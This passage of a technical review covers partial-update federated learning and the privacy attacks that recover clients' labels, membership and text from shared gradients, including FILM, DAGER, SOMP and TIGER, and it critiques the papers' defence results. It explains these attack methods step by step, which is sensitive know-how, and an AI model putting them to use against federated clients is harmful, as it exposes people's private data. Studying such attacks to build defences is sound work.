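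An attacker can naturally combine updates from several rounds, because a client usually trains on the same records each time. Wang and colleagues argue that a partial update protects images because it gives the attacker fewer equations for recovering them, but each further round supplies more. The attacker has to allow for the model changing between rounds, but it knows the model at the start of each. Freezing helps the attacker in one way. While a FedPart client trains one layer, all the others keep the values the server sent, so the server knows them exactly at every local step. A FedLAMA client's delayed layers drift away from any version the server has seen.

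### Different layers for different clients

In a FedPart round, all clients train the same layer. Most of the recent work gives different clients different parts, so that the whole model can be trained in every round. In *FedPLT* (2026), each client trains its own fixed subset of layers, and the server averages each weight over the clients that trained it. The client never trains its remaining layers, so the server never gets its updates for them. The paper includes a convergence proof for fixed schemes of this kind.

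Clients in *FedBCD* (2026) train all parameters, but each uploads only one block, plus a small block that all clients share. The shared block improves accuracy significantly, according to the paper. This design saves communication but little computation, and it lacks the anchoring that FedPart gets from frozen layers.

Wang and Tan designed ParaBlock++ for phones in remote areas that connect through satellites. It divides the model into as many blocks as there are groups of clients. Each group trains one block and passes it to another group, with much of the sending done during the next round of training. On image classification, the system learned faster at first than its competitors and ended with similar accuracy, using fewer rounds and less communication.

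Other systems choose layers to suit the hardware. *LLM at Network Edge* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes large language models and gives each client as many layers as its computing capacity allows, so that slow devices do not hold up the rest. *FedFreeze* (2025) tested layer freezing on clusters of Raspberry Pi and Jetson Nano computers. On three image datasets, it reports a better balance of speed and accuracy than earlier freezing methods.

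The idea is also used for training within data centres, where privacy is not the concern. In *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training*, Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 32 machines, each of which updated only its own fixed subset of the parameters. The model predicted text about as well as models trained with earlier methods that communicate equally rarely, and each machine needed less memory and computation.

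## Freezing or withholding the layers known to leak

FedLAMA chooses which layers a client sends by how much they change, and FedPart sends layers in turn. A designer worried about privacy might instead hold back the parts whose updates make private data easiest to infer. These are the word embeddings in a language model, and the head and any batch-normalisation statistics in a classifier.

### Word embeddings

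A language model starts with an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. Looking up a word's row is equivalent to multiplying the matrix by an input with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is the outer product of error and input, so the lookup's gradient is nonzero only in the rows of words that occur. The server can therefore list the words in a client's batch, though not their order. If the client takes several local steps of plain gradient descent, the server can still list all the words that occur in any of the batches, because their rows change.

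Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, turned such lists into sentences. Their attack, FILM, needs only the model and one client's gradient, and it has three steps:

1. The attacker reads the words from the embedding gradient. The position embeddings, a similar table for places in the sentence, give away the length of the longest sentence.
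2. The attacker has the shared model write a sentence from those words. It extends the most promising partial sentences one word at a time, with a penalty for repeated word pairs.
3. The attacker rearranges phrases and then single words to improve a score. The score adds the sentence's perplexity to the length of the gradient it would produce. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

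In the paper's worked example, step 2 produces a sentence in which the mouse chases the cat, and step 3 turns it round.

Gupta and colleagues tested FILM on GPT-2 (117 million parameters), using Wikipedia text and emails from the energy company Enron. They recovered single sentences almost perfectly, and large parts of one sentence from batches of 128. Recovering several sentences from the same batch was harder. With 16 sentences in a batch, 100 attempts recovered about 34% of them, but only 7% of the attempts produced a good match, and an attacker would still have to identify those. The threshold for a good match was low, a ROUGE-L score above 0.25. In one reconstruction, a man's fatal plane crash on the way to Bangui in 1959 became a crash in 2015 on the way to Guadalcanal.

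Training makes the attack stronger because the model that generates the guesses gradually memorises the clients' text. The average ROUGE-L score rose from 0.41 with the public GPT-2 to 0.53 after training on the Wikipedia text.

The table compares defences on the Wikipedia text with batches of 16. Pruning means setting the smallest gradient entries to zero.

| Defence | Perplexity | Share of the batch's words recovered |
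|---|---|---|
| None | 11.46 | 100% |
| Pruning 99.99% of entries | 19.21 | 90% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 15 | 11.98 | 49% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 12.86 | 17% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 16.31 | 0% |
| Frozen word embeddings | 11.48 | 0% |

Freezing GPT-2's embeddings seems to do little harm only because the model had already learned good ones from public text. When Gupta and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, freezing the embeddings raised perplexity from 27.31 to 118.69.

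The last row is zero because a frozen matrix has no update, and the first step of FILM needs one. The test does not cover attacks that use other parts of the update. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes an earlier attack, APRIL, that recovers a whole sequence from the position embeddings when the batch holds one record. A client that freezes only the word embeddings is still exposed to this attack. Later attacks use layers in the middle of the network and need neither embedding table.

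### The classifier head

The head computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose the scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second class is correct, the gradient for the head's biases is

(0.67, 0.24, 0.09) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.67, −0.76, 0.09).

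The only negative entry in the bias gradient marks the label. The label can also be recovered from a head without biases, because the gradient of each class's row of weights equals that class's error times the features. After ReLU the features are never negative, so only the correct class's row can contain negative entries.

With a batch, the gradient entry for a class is the sum of its predicted probabilities minus the number of records in that class. Suppose a batch of four has two records in the first class and one in each of the other two, and the probabilities for the three classes sum to 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0. The summed gradient is (−0.4, 0.4, 0), and its signs reveal only that the first class is present. A server that can estimate the three sums can subtract the gradient from them to get the counts 2, 1 and 1. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024)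 reviews several ways to estimate the sums. One runs dummy inputs through the shared model. Another extends this to several local steps by interpolating between the estimates for the model before and after training.

A FedRep client withholds both the gradient and the weights of its head, so the server cannot read the label from the head's gradient. The server also lacks a complete copy of the client's model, so it would have to make up a head to attempt gradient matching.

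FedBABU's clients also send no head update, but its frozen random head offers much less protection because the server knows the head's weight matrix W. Let p be the predicted probabilities and y the one-hot label vector. The error that reaches the head's input is Wᵀ(p − y). If the body ends in a layer with biases, the gradient for those biases contains this error wherever the ReLU is active. If there are at least as many active features as classes, the server can usually solve for p − y and find the negative entry as before.

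The same arithmetic limits the frozen-embedding defence. In a language model, the classes are the vocabulary and the label at each position is the next word. If the client trains and shares a separate output head, the head's gradient can expose the words that freezing the embeddings was meant to hide. This does not happen in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to look up words and to score the next word, so freezing the embeddings also freezes the head. If that shared matrix is trained, scoring also gives small gradients to the rows of words absent from the client's text, and the server has to distinguish these from the rows of words that occur.

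### Membership inference layer by layer

Training pushes the gradient of each training record towards zero, so these records tend to produce smaller gradients than records the model was not trained on. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained a second network to detect this difference. The attacker runs a record through the target model and computes each layer's output and gradient, which the second network uses to estimate whether the record was in the training data.

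The layers were tested separately on AlexNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-100. The attack was tested on equal numbers of members and non-members of the training set, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Layer | Accuracy using its output, % | Accuracy using its gradient, % |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Second to last | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| Third to last | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| Fourth to last | – | 72.6 |

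Later layers leaked more, but the last layer was only 2.5 points above the fourth from last. Combining the gradients of all four layers gave 75.15%, so they mostly leak the same information.

The output column is the better guide to what a server could learn without the head, because the server can compute the second-to-last layer's output without the last layer. The gradient column does not show this, since the gradient of any earlier layer depends on the loss, and the loss depends on the head. An attack using the second-to-last layer's output alone reached 74.1%, so on this evidence a personal head would lower the attacker's score by half a point. But the network was badly overfitted, with 99% accuracy on its training data and 44% on new images, and the attacker already knew half of the training set. The model was also trained in one place, whereas FedRep averages the body over many clients.

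In the federated tests, four participants shared every layer and sent an update after each pass through their data. A server that only observed five rounds of updates identified which records were in the training data with 85.1% accuracy for AlexNet and 66.4% for a network trained on Texas hospital discharge records. The AlexNet result used updates from passes 100 to 300. Updates from passes 5 to 25 gave only 57.4%, because the network learns general features first and memorises unusual records later. A malicious server raised the attack's accuracy on AlexNet to 92.1% by increasing the model's loss on the records in question and no longer sending the target the other participants' contributions. If a record is in the target's data, local training quickly lowers the loss on it again.

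*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists partial sharing as one of four kinds of defence, alongside secure aggregation, added noise and anomaly detection. It also describes attacks that track how the model's output for one record changes over the training rounds. A server without the head can't compute that output directly, but it can still track the shared features.

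### Batch statistics

FedBN clients keep their batch-normalisation parameters local to adapt to their own data. These parameters can also help an attacker, because knowing the mean and variance of a client's batch lets the attacker normalise dummy images exactly as the client normalised the real ones.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues, in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the published code for Geiping and colleagues' attack gives the attacker the private batch's exact statistics, which clients don't need to send. They ran the attack with only the averages over all the training data, which clients released at the end of training, as a rough guide to the batch's statistics. The attacker could recover a single ImageNet photograph with the exact statistics, but the reconstruction was unrecognisable when only the averages were available.

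Reconstructions of small pictures worsened less when the attacker lacked the statistics. They were scored with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, so a higher score means a worse reconstruction. For CIFAR-10 images in batches of 16, the average rose from 0.41 with the statistics to 0.49 without them. Another table in the paper gives 0.45 for what appears to be the same attack with the statistics, which would halve the difference. In batches of 32, the average rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. The attacker knew the labels in all of these tests. Reconstructions were worse when the attacker had to guess the labels as well.

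Clients often send running averages of batch statistics, from which the server can sometimes recover the mean of a single batch. After each batch, the new running mean is typically 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch mean. If a feature's running mean moves from 5.0 to 5.3 in one step, the server can calculate the batch mean as (5.3 − 4.5)/0.1 = 8. If the batch held one image, 8 is that image's own average for the feature. After many local steps, the server can recover only a weighted mixture of the batch means.

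Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) built an attack that uses these running averages in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* They simulated nine hospitals training an 18-layer ResNet on chest X-rays. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 images each, and the ninth had one. Geiping and colleagues' attack failed even on the ninth hospital, because it was designed for statistics that stay fixed while the client trains. The new attack recovered a recognisable version of that hospital's X-ray.

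The attack did not expose the other eight hospitals. It started from the average of a public set of X-rays, and for these hospitals the reconstructions were less similar to the real images than that average was. Reconstructions from late rounds looked like convincing X-rays but matched no patient in the training data. However, a client with one record is realistic, as *CENSOR* (2025) points out that some clients in a federation often have only one or a few records.

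Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that withholding the batch-normalisation statistics, as FedBN does, defeats the attack but leaves no common model at the end. They also say that hiding the current weights of only the most important layers can be enough, though they base this on experience rather than a measured result. Their experiments show that their own attack needs the statistics, but other attacks may not.

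### Attacks on full updates in realistic training

The benefit of withholding a layer is limited to the harm that the attack it prevents would have caused. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* therefore distinguishes worst-case diagnostic tests from the conditions of production systems.

Zhu and colleagues ran nine published attacks against federated training in which clients took many local steps. In the easier setting, 100 clients had about 500 CIFAR images each and trained in batches of 10. The original gradient-matching attack, from *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, produced unrecognisable images. Geiping and colleagues' version produced a few vaguely recognisable images, but only coloured noise when clients had ten times as much data, used batches of 50 or made five passes over their data instead of one. A third attack recovered good images only when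 the network had one hidden layer and each client had about 50 images.

Two attacks seemed to succeed. One used a pretrained image generator, and its pictures improved when clients had more data, which should have made the attack harder. It recovered nothing with an untrained generator, so the pictures had come mainly from the generator. The other, Robbing the Fed, did recover clients' images, but it needs extra layers in front of the model. With those layers, an 18-layer ResNet that otherwise reached 86% accuracy failed to converge.

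Zhu and colleagues conclude that no existing attack works without altering the model or breaking the protocol. However, they used the original papers' attack settings, which were mostly tuned for single gradients. Later attacks have weakened the conclusion, including Ghosh and Bhattacharya's, which recovered small images after 250 local steps.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that older attacks fail because their search stops too early, even though the gradient still identifies the data. When they ran the iDLG attack on a small network, it stalled at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the target, with reconstructions of only 10 to 11 dB. The true images with visible noise added gave a distance below 0.1, so the attack had not come close to a match. Their own attack, FedLeak, matches only a selected part of the gradient and penalises large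 gradients of the dummy data. They report faithful reconstructions under settings drawn from published studies and industrial software, with an honest-but-curious server that has no batch statistics.

This undercuts the protection that Hatamizadeh and colleagues expected from withholding those statistics. It also suggests that a few missing layers need not stop an attacker, since FedLeak deliberately ignores part of the gradient. Withholding a few layers may also leave the gradient too large for Du and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a false solution only when the gradient has fewer entries than the batch has input values. An 18-layer ResNet with 1,000 classes has about 11.7 million parameters, of which the head holds about 0.5 million. Without the head, the gradient still has about 11.2 million entries, far more than the 4.8 million values in 32 ImageNet pictures. A batch of 128 pictures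 has 19.3 million values, so the theorem applies even when the client sends the whole gradient. A personal head may still hinder FedLeak, which assumes that the server knows all the weights.

A malicious server may no longer need to add conspicuous layers to the model. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack that recovers records from realistically large batches by reconstructing the inputs of fully connected layers, without changing the model's architecture.

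Large batches also protect individual records better than they protect traits that a client's records share. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, tried to infer such traits, including the identity of the user who supplied the data. When all the records in a batch shared the trait, larger batches made every attack they tested more successful, because averaging removes the differences between records but keeps what they share. On a table of census records, an attacker with only 100 sample records of its own inferred a hidden property with an AUROC of 0.92.

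## Reconstructing text from the gradient of a single layer

Wang and colleagues, who designed FedPart, expect partial updates to leak less because they give the attacker fewer equations to solve for the input. Each weight's update supplies one equation, and the number of unknown input values stays the same when a client sends one layer instead of ten.

They tested the idea on images, attacking an eight-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with the 2019 gradient-matching method of Zhu and colleagues. Reconstructions averaged 17.07 dB from the whole network's gradient, 12.53 dB from the first convolutional layer's gradient alone, and 13.84 dB from the final fully connected layer's. The best reconstruction dropped further, from 25.57 dB with the whole gradient to 15.02 dB with the first layer and 16.88 dB with the last. Its typical pixel error rose from about 5% of the brightness range to 18% and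 14%, respectively.

The whole-network result comes from a model trained with FedAvg for 100 rounds, while the single-layer results come from a different model, trained with FedPart for five cycles. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the models rather than the number of layers the attacker saw. The attack was also an old one that Geiping and colleagues had already improved on.

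The counting argument is sound for a very small layer. A first layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, has 1,728 weights, while a CIFAR picture has 3,072 values. Du and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees that at least one other picture gives the same gradient. The matrices in a language model are far larger, so the same comparison does not give this guarantee.

### Matching the gradient of one matrix

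Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, tested how little of a transformer's gradient an attacker needs to reconstruct text. A transformer first represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the standard BERT model the list has 768 numbers, and 12 layers update it in turn. In each layer, three matrices turn each token's list into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with every token's key to set the proportions in which it mixes the values, and a fourth matrix, the attention output, recombines the mixture. Two larger feed-forward matrices then process each token separately.

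The attack extends LAMP, an earlier gradient-matching attack on text. LAMP adjusts random embeddings until their gradient resembles the observed one, and uses a language model to put the recovered words into a plausible order. Li and colleagues kept LAMP's settings but compared only the gradients of chosen matrices:

minimise Σ (1 − cos(G′, G)) over the chosen matrices,

where G is the observed gradient of a matrix and G′ is the gradient that the dummy text produces for it. If the attacker sees one query matrix, the sum has a single term.

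The attacker must still know every weight in the model, because computing G′ means running the dummy text forward through the whole network and backpropagating the error from the output. The experiment therefore applies to a client with frozen layers, or to a FedPart client whose other layers are not being trained that round, because the server knows those weights. It does not cover a client with a personal head, whose weights the server does not know.

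Li and colleagues used three datasets. CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not, while SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain excerpts from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They attacked ten random batches in each test. The table gives ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100 for the standard BERT, with one sentence per batch except in the last column.

| Gradient the attacker matches | Share of parameters, % | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | CoLA, four sentences |
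|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (LAMP) | 100 | 80.0 | 85.6 | 34.6 | 43.8 |
| All 12 layers | 77.69 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 35.9 | 46.5 |
| Layer 1 | 6.47 | 58.7 | 82.1 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| Layer 1, query | 0.54 | 65.0 | 79.7 | 36.7 | 35.9 |
| Layer 1, key | 0.54 | 66.0 | 86.2 | 37.8 | – |
| Layer 1, attention output | 0.54 | 57.0 | 73.9 | 25.5 | 33.9 |
| Layer 1, first feed-forward matrix | 2.15 | 54.0 | 66.9 | 30.2 | 35.0 |
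| Layer 1, second feed-forward matrix | 2.15 | 58.4 | 80.6 | 29.6 | 35.2 |

On CoLA, Li and colleagues attacked each of the 12 layers and each of the 72 matrices separately, and the middle layers leaked most. The gradient of any one of layers 6 to 9 gave a score close to that of the whole model, as did the gradients of four single matrices (the keys of layers 4 and 8, the query of layer 5 and the attention output of layer 6). From layer 9 alone, the attack recovered "harriet alternated folk songs and pop songs together" without an error. Each score averages only ten sentences, so the highest of the 72 matrix scores is probably a little too high, and the pattern across neighbouring layers is better evidence than any single score.

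The attack also worked on a fine-tuned BERT, on the larger version of BERT and on the much smaller TinyBERT. On TinyBERT, using only the gradient of the second feed-forward matrix in layer 1 gave a score of 88.1 on CoLA, slightly higher than the 86.3 from the whole gradient.

Reconstruction is much worse with larger batches. With four CoLA sentences, the ROUGE-L score for the query matrix of layer 1 fell from 65.0 to 35.9. ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words the original and reconstructed texts share, fell from 26.6 to 4.5. A ROUGE-L score in the thirties can therefore mean a few correct words in roughly the right order and almost no intact phrases. Using the whole gradient was little better, with a ROUGE-2 of 11.5.

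Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used small batches and sentences averaging fewer than 25 words, and that they tested only classification. They also left out the network delays, asynchronous updates and differences in client data found in real deployments. Their clients send the gradient of a single step, whereas a FedPart client makes eight passes through its data before it sends a layer.

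### Why counting equations misleads

The gradient of the query matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, one for each weight. Its rank is at most the number of input tokens, here 25, so the entries are not independent. A 768 × 768 matrix of rank b contains b(2 × 768 − b) independent numbers, or about 37,800 for b = 25. The unknowns are 25 embeddings of 768 numbers each, or 19,200 numbers in total.

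Even this one matrix, then, has about twice as many equations as unknowns. In general, for b tokens and embeddings of length d, the ratio of independent numbers to unknowns is

b(2d − b) / (bd) = 2 − b/d.

The ratio of equations to unknowns starts near 2 and falls to 1 when the number of tokens equals the embedding dimension. With more tokens, the gradient matrix cannot gain rank, so the unknowns outnumber the equations.

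There are also far fewer real unknowns than 19,200, because each token's list of 768 numbers must come from a fixed vocabulary, which images don't have. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, roughly the size of GPT-2's, a choice of 25 tokens amounts to at most about 390 bits, which would fit into thirteen 32-bit numbers.

Counting equations also can't explain which attacks succeed. On CoLA, the gradient of layer 1's query matrix gave a higher ROUGE score than the gradient of the whole layer, which includes that matrix. Extra equations cannot remove information, so the difference must come from the search or from chance. Fan and colleagues' FedLeak attack deliberately leaves out part of the gradient to help the search. A ROUGE score measures how well one search went, so a low score doesn't show that the gradient contains little information about the text.

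### A noise experiment that does not add up

Li and colleagues then tested differential privacy on SST-2, with one sentence per batch. They used DP-SGD, the standard method for clipping gradients and adding noise during training, with a clipping bound of 1 and noise multipliers σ from 0.01 to 0.5. The utility column below gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance) of a BERT trained for two epochs with that noise.

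| σ | ε | Information limit, nats | ROUGE-L, whole gradient | ROUGE-L, layer 1 | ROUGE-L, query of layer 1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 85.6 | 82.1 | 79.7 | – |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁸ | 5,000 | 68.3 | 56.4 | 64.5 | 0.773 |
| 0.1 | 574.55 | 50 | 68.3 | 62.3 | 56.0 | 0.709 |
| 0.3 | 9.38 | 5.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 2 | 64.9 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 0 |

At σ = 0.5 the model's F1 score was 0.675, no better than always answering "positive" when 51% of the sentences are positive. The attack still scored about 60 using the gradient of one layer or one matrix. Li and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD offers limited protection while ruining the model.

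The third column, which is not in the paper, makes that conclusion hard to accept. If an entry of the gradient has mean square p and the noise has variance σ², the noisy entry carries at most ½ ln(1 + p/σ²) nats of information about the input, which is never more than p/(2σ²). Clipping to length 1 means that the values of p add up to at most 1, so the whole gradient carries at most 1/(2σ²) nats, however many entries it has. At σ = 0.5 this limit is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, which would let an attacker tell apart about seven equally likely sentences. The limit falls 2,500-fold from the first noisy row to the last, but the scores hardly change.

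So the noise probably did not enter the attacked gradient in this way. Li and colleagues give the clipping bound and the multipliers but do not say how they added noise to that gradient. They may have trained the model with noise and then attacked clean gradients. Or the software may have divided the noise by the training batch size, as is usual when averaging, which would have left much less noise in the attacked gradient. Either would explain why the scores stay flat.

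Neither explains why the score for the whole gradient dropped from 85.6 to 68.3 at the smallest noise level, where the limit of 5,000 nats is ample. Two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning do not explain it, since the fine-tuned BERT scored 85.7 without noise. The two tests may have used different sentences, which could matter with only ten per test. Li and colleagues also did not run the attack on pure noise, so it is unclear what it would score there. The paper's code should show how the noise was applied. As published, the experiment is not good evidence that differential privacy with ε = 1.87 fails to protect text.

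### Testing tokens one at a time

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, avoid the search that limits gradient matching. Let Z be the matrix whose b rows are the inputs to an attention layer, one for each token in the batch, and let E hold the errors that flow back to the queries. The gradient for the query matrix is

ZᵀE,

so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the rows of Z. If b is smaller than the embedding length d, and E has full rank b, then the columns span exactly the same space as the client's embeddings. A wrong token's embedding almost never lies in that space, because a b-dimensional slice of d-dimensional space has no volume.

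Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the client's text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). If their errors are (1, 2) and (1, −1), the gradient has columns (1, 1, 3) and (2, −1, 3). In both columns, the third number equals twice the first plus the second, and the same holds for every vector in the plane they span. The server can now test each embedding in its vocabulary against this relation. The true tokens pass, since 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 and 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. A token with embedding (1, 1, 1) fails, since 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, not 1.

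The attack runs this test twice:

1. It tests every token in the vocabulary at every position against the first layer's query gradient and keeps those that pass. Rounding errors mean that a true embedding never lies exactly in the span, so the attack accepts any whose distance from it is below a threshold.
2. It builds sentences from the surviving tokens and tests them against the second layer's query gradient. In a decoder, such as GPT-2, each position depends only on the tokens before it. The attack can therefore extend a sentence by one token, run it through the first layer, and keep the extension only if the result lies in the span.

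For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first step cut GPT-2's 50,000 or so possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second step found the correct 32.

The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, for two decoders with embeddings of different lengths.

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (d = 768), CoLA | GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | LLaMA-2 7B (d = 4,096), CoLA | LLaMA-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes |
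|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |

The attack on GPT-2 collapses as the number of tokens approaches 768, where the counting ratio reaches 1. As batches grow, Rotten Tomatoes reaches this limit first because its sentences are longer. The limit for LLaMA-2 is more than five times higher, so a bigger model leaks more, though attacking a batch of 128 took over two hours. The attack also works on long sequences below the limit. On GPT-2, DAGER recovered all of a single court document cut to 512 tokens, while LAMP reached a ROUGE-1 of 10.1.

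BERT is harder for DAGER to attack because it is an encoder, so every position depends on the whole sentence. DAGER cannot check a sentence word by word and has to try complete combinations of words, stopping after ten million. It still recovered batches of one or two sentences almost perfectly. With four CoLA sentences, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 94.0 using the gradients of two query matrices, about 1% of the parameters. Li, Xu and Dras got 50.3 from LAMP using the gradient of the entire model. With eight sentences, DAGER's ROUGE-1 fell to 67.8.

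Several of the defences described earlier do nothing against DAGER. Freezing the word embeddings defeated FILM, but DAGER does not use their gradient. A personal head would hinder gradient matching, but DAGER runs text only through the first layer and needs neither the labels nor the head's weights. A client that trained its own embeddings and kept them private would be better protected, since the server would not know which vectors to test.

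Petrov and colleagues' attack also worked when the client took many local training steps. It reached a ROUGE-1 of 95.4 against a GPT-2 client that made ten passes over 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences in batches of four, or 40 steps. The score fell to 84.2 when the learning rate was five times as high. Freezing the embeddings can help the attacker. The first layer's inputs are then the same at every local step, so under plain gradient descent the sum of all the steps still lies in the span of the client's tokens. In that case, the client is protected only if it trains on enough text in a round, more than about 30 sentences of 25 tokens for GPT-2 or about 160 for LLaMA-2.

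As published, DAGER needs the gradients of the first two layers, but the theorem holds for any layer. An attacker who saw only the query gradient of a decoder's fifth layer could, in principle, rebuild a sentence token by token, running each candidate opening through the first four layers and testing the result. For one sentence of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that means about 1.25 million tests, so withholding the first layers' gradients would mainly add to the attacker's computing time. DAGER cannot recover the last token of each sentence when a model learns to predict the next word, because that token serves only as a target.

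### Longer texts: SOMP

DAGER works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding length, and batches of long documents break that condition. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) instead scores how well each token fits the span, rather than applying a pass-or-fail test. A transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own slice of the query matrix. A wrong token may fit one head's slice by chance, but a true one should fit most of them. SOMP ranks tokens by how closely they fit, how consistently they fit across heads, and a third score based on the feed-forward gradient, then keeps the best. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the second layer's gradient and the model's estimate of how fluent each continuation is.

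The last stage separates the sentences in the batch. The attack computes the gradient of every candidate sentence and picks the one that best matches the observed gradient. It fits a weight to that candidate's gradient, subtracts the weighted gradient from the observed one, and looks for the candidate that best matches the remainder, refitting all the weights each time. It stops when it has as many sentences as the batch or when almost nothing remains. Removing this stage hurt the attack more than removing any other part.

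Li and Li compared SOMP with their own version of DAGER on GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. The IMDB texts are full film reviews, cut to at most 512 tokens. The scores are ROUGE-L.

| Texts in the batch | CoLA, DAGER | CoLA, SOMP | IMDB, DAGER | IMDB, SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.9 | 96.3 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 87.8 | 94.5 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

SOMP has a large lead on long reviews, but Li and Li's version of DAGER looks weaker than the original. Petrov and colleagues used DAGER to recover batches of 16 CoLA sentences perfectly from GPT-2, whose shorter embeddings should make the task harder. DAGER's condition should also hold for four IMDB reviews on GPT-J, since they contain at most 2,048 tokens, half the model's embedding length of 4,096. Sixteen reviews can exceed 4,096 tokens, so SOMP's score of 76.4 at that batch size is more interesting.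 Li and Li also report that SOMP recovers meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews and from FedAvg updates.

SOMP takes little compute. Against GPT-2, it took 11 to 22 minutes to attack a batch of 16 reviews on a consumer graphics card, depending on how many candidates it kept, while DAGER took 19. SOMP was often slower than DAGER on short sentences. Li and Li expect SOMP to work less well on compressed or noisy gradients, because its first stage might discard true tokens. They did not test it against DP-SGD with clipping.

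### Noisy gradients: TIGER

A pass-or-fail test is also vulnerable to noise. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a distance that an optimiser can reduce. The attack runs random embeddings through the model and adjusts them to bring their representations closer to the spans given by the query gradients of the first 15 layers. It then replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary. Because the distances are added up across layers, the result doesn't depend on a clear signal from any single layer. The attack assumes that the server knows the number of texts and their lengths.

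For a decoder, the attack recovers one token at a time, trying 500 starting points for each. When it starts a new text, a penalty keeps it from finding the same opening again. For an encoder, the attack has to optimise the whole batch together, and the recovered texts tend to collapse into copies of one another. A second loss prevents this by requiring the recovered text to account for the entire span. Without this loss, ROUGE-1 on four passages fell from 72.2 to 41.4.

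Kalikman and colleagues attacked Gemma 3, a decoder with 4 billion parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. They added noise of standard deviation σ to every gradient entry. The table shows ROUGE-L averaged over ten batches.

| Passages in the batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, σ = 10⁻⁵ | TIGER, σ = 10⁻⁴ | TIGER, σ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 67.8 |
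| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 89.4 | 49.6 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 90.4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 41.6 | 26.0 |
| 8 | 85.7 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 26.7 | 17.8 |

DAGER scored zero at every noise level, but Kalikman and colleagues kept its first threshold at 10⁻⁵, and a looser one might have raised the score. The two teams, which share members, also report different results for reduced precision. DAGER scored above 99 on LLaMA models with 16-bit numbers in the 2024 tests, but dropped to zero on Gemma with a 16-bit format in the 2026 tests, where TIGER lost about five points. Different models or thresholds may explain the difference.

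Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions against federated learning defended by differential privacy. That overstates the result, because they added noise without clipping, which gives no ε. The noise was also mild. When they fine-tuned Gemma to answer questions about invented stories, accuracy barely changed until σ exceeded 10⁻², ten times the largest noise in their attacks. Even at σ = 10⁻³, the attack recovered little from eight passages. A client could apparently add much more noise than they used in the attacks and keep a useful model.

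Encoders were harder to attack. On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million parameters, TIGER scored 86.7 for one passage and 50.7 for 16 without noise, and 41.4 and 17.5 with noise of 10⁻⁵. LAMP scored only 9.8 for a single passage without noise, even with tuned settings and a stronger language model than its designers had used. The results that Li, Xu and Dras obtained on BERT with an attack built on LAMP may therefore not carry over to newer encoders.

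TIGER's score on noisy gradients rose quickly as Kalikman and colleagues added the first few layers, then levelled off between 10 and 15 layers. So a client that sends one layer at a time would weaken this attack in any single round, but the server could collect the missing layers over a full FedPart cycle.

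## Fine-tuning large models with LoRA: what it saves and what it leaks

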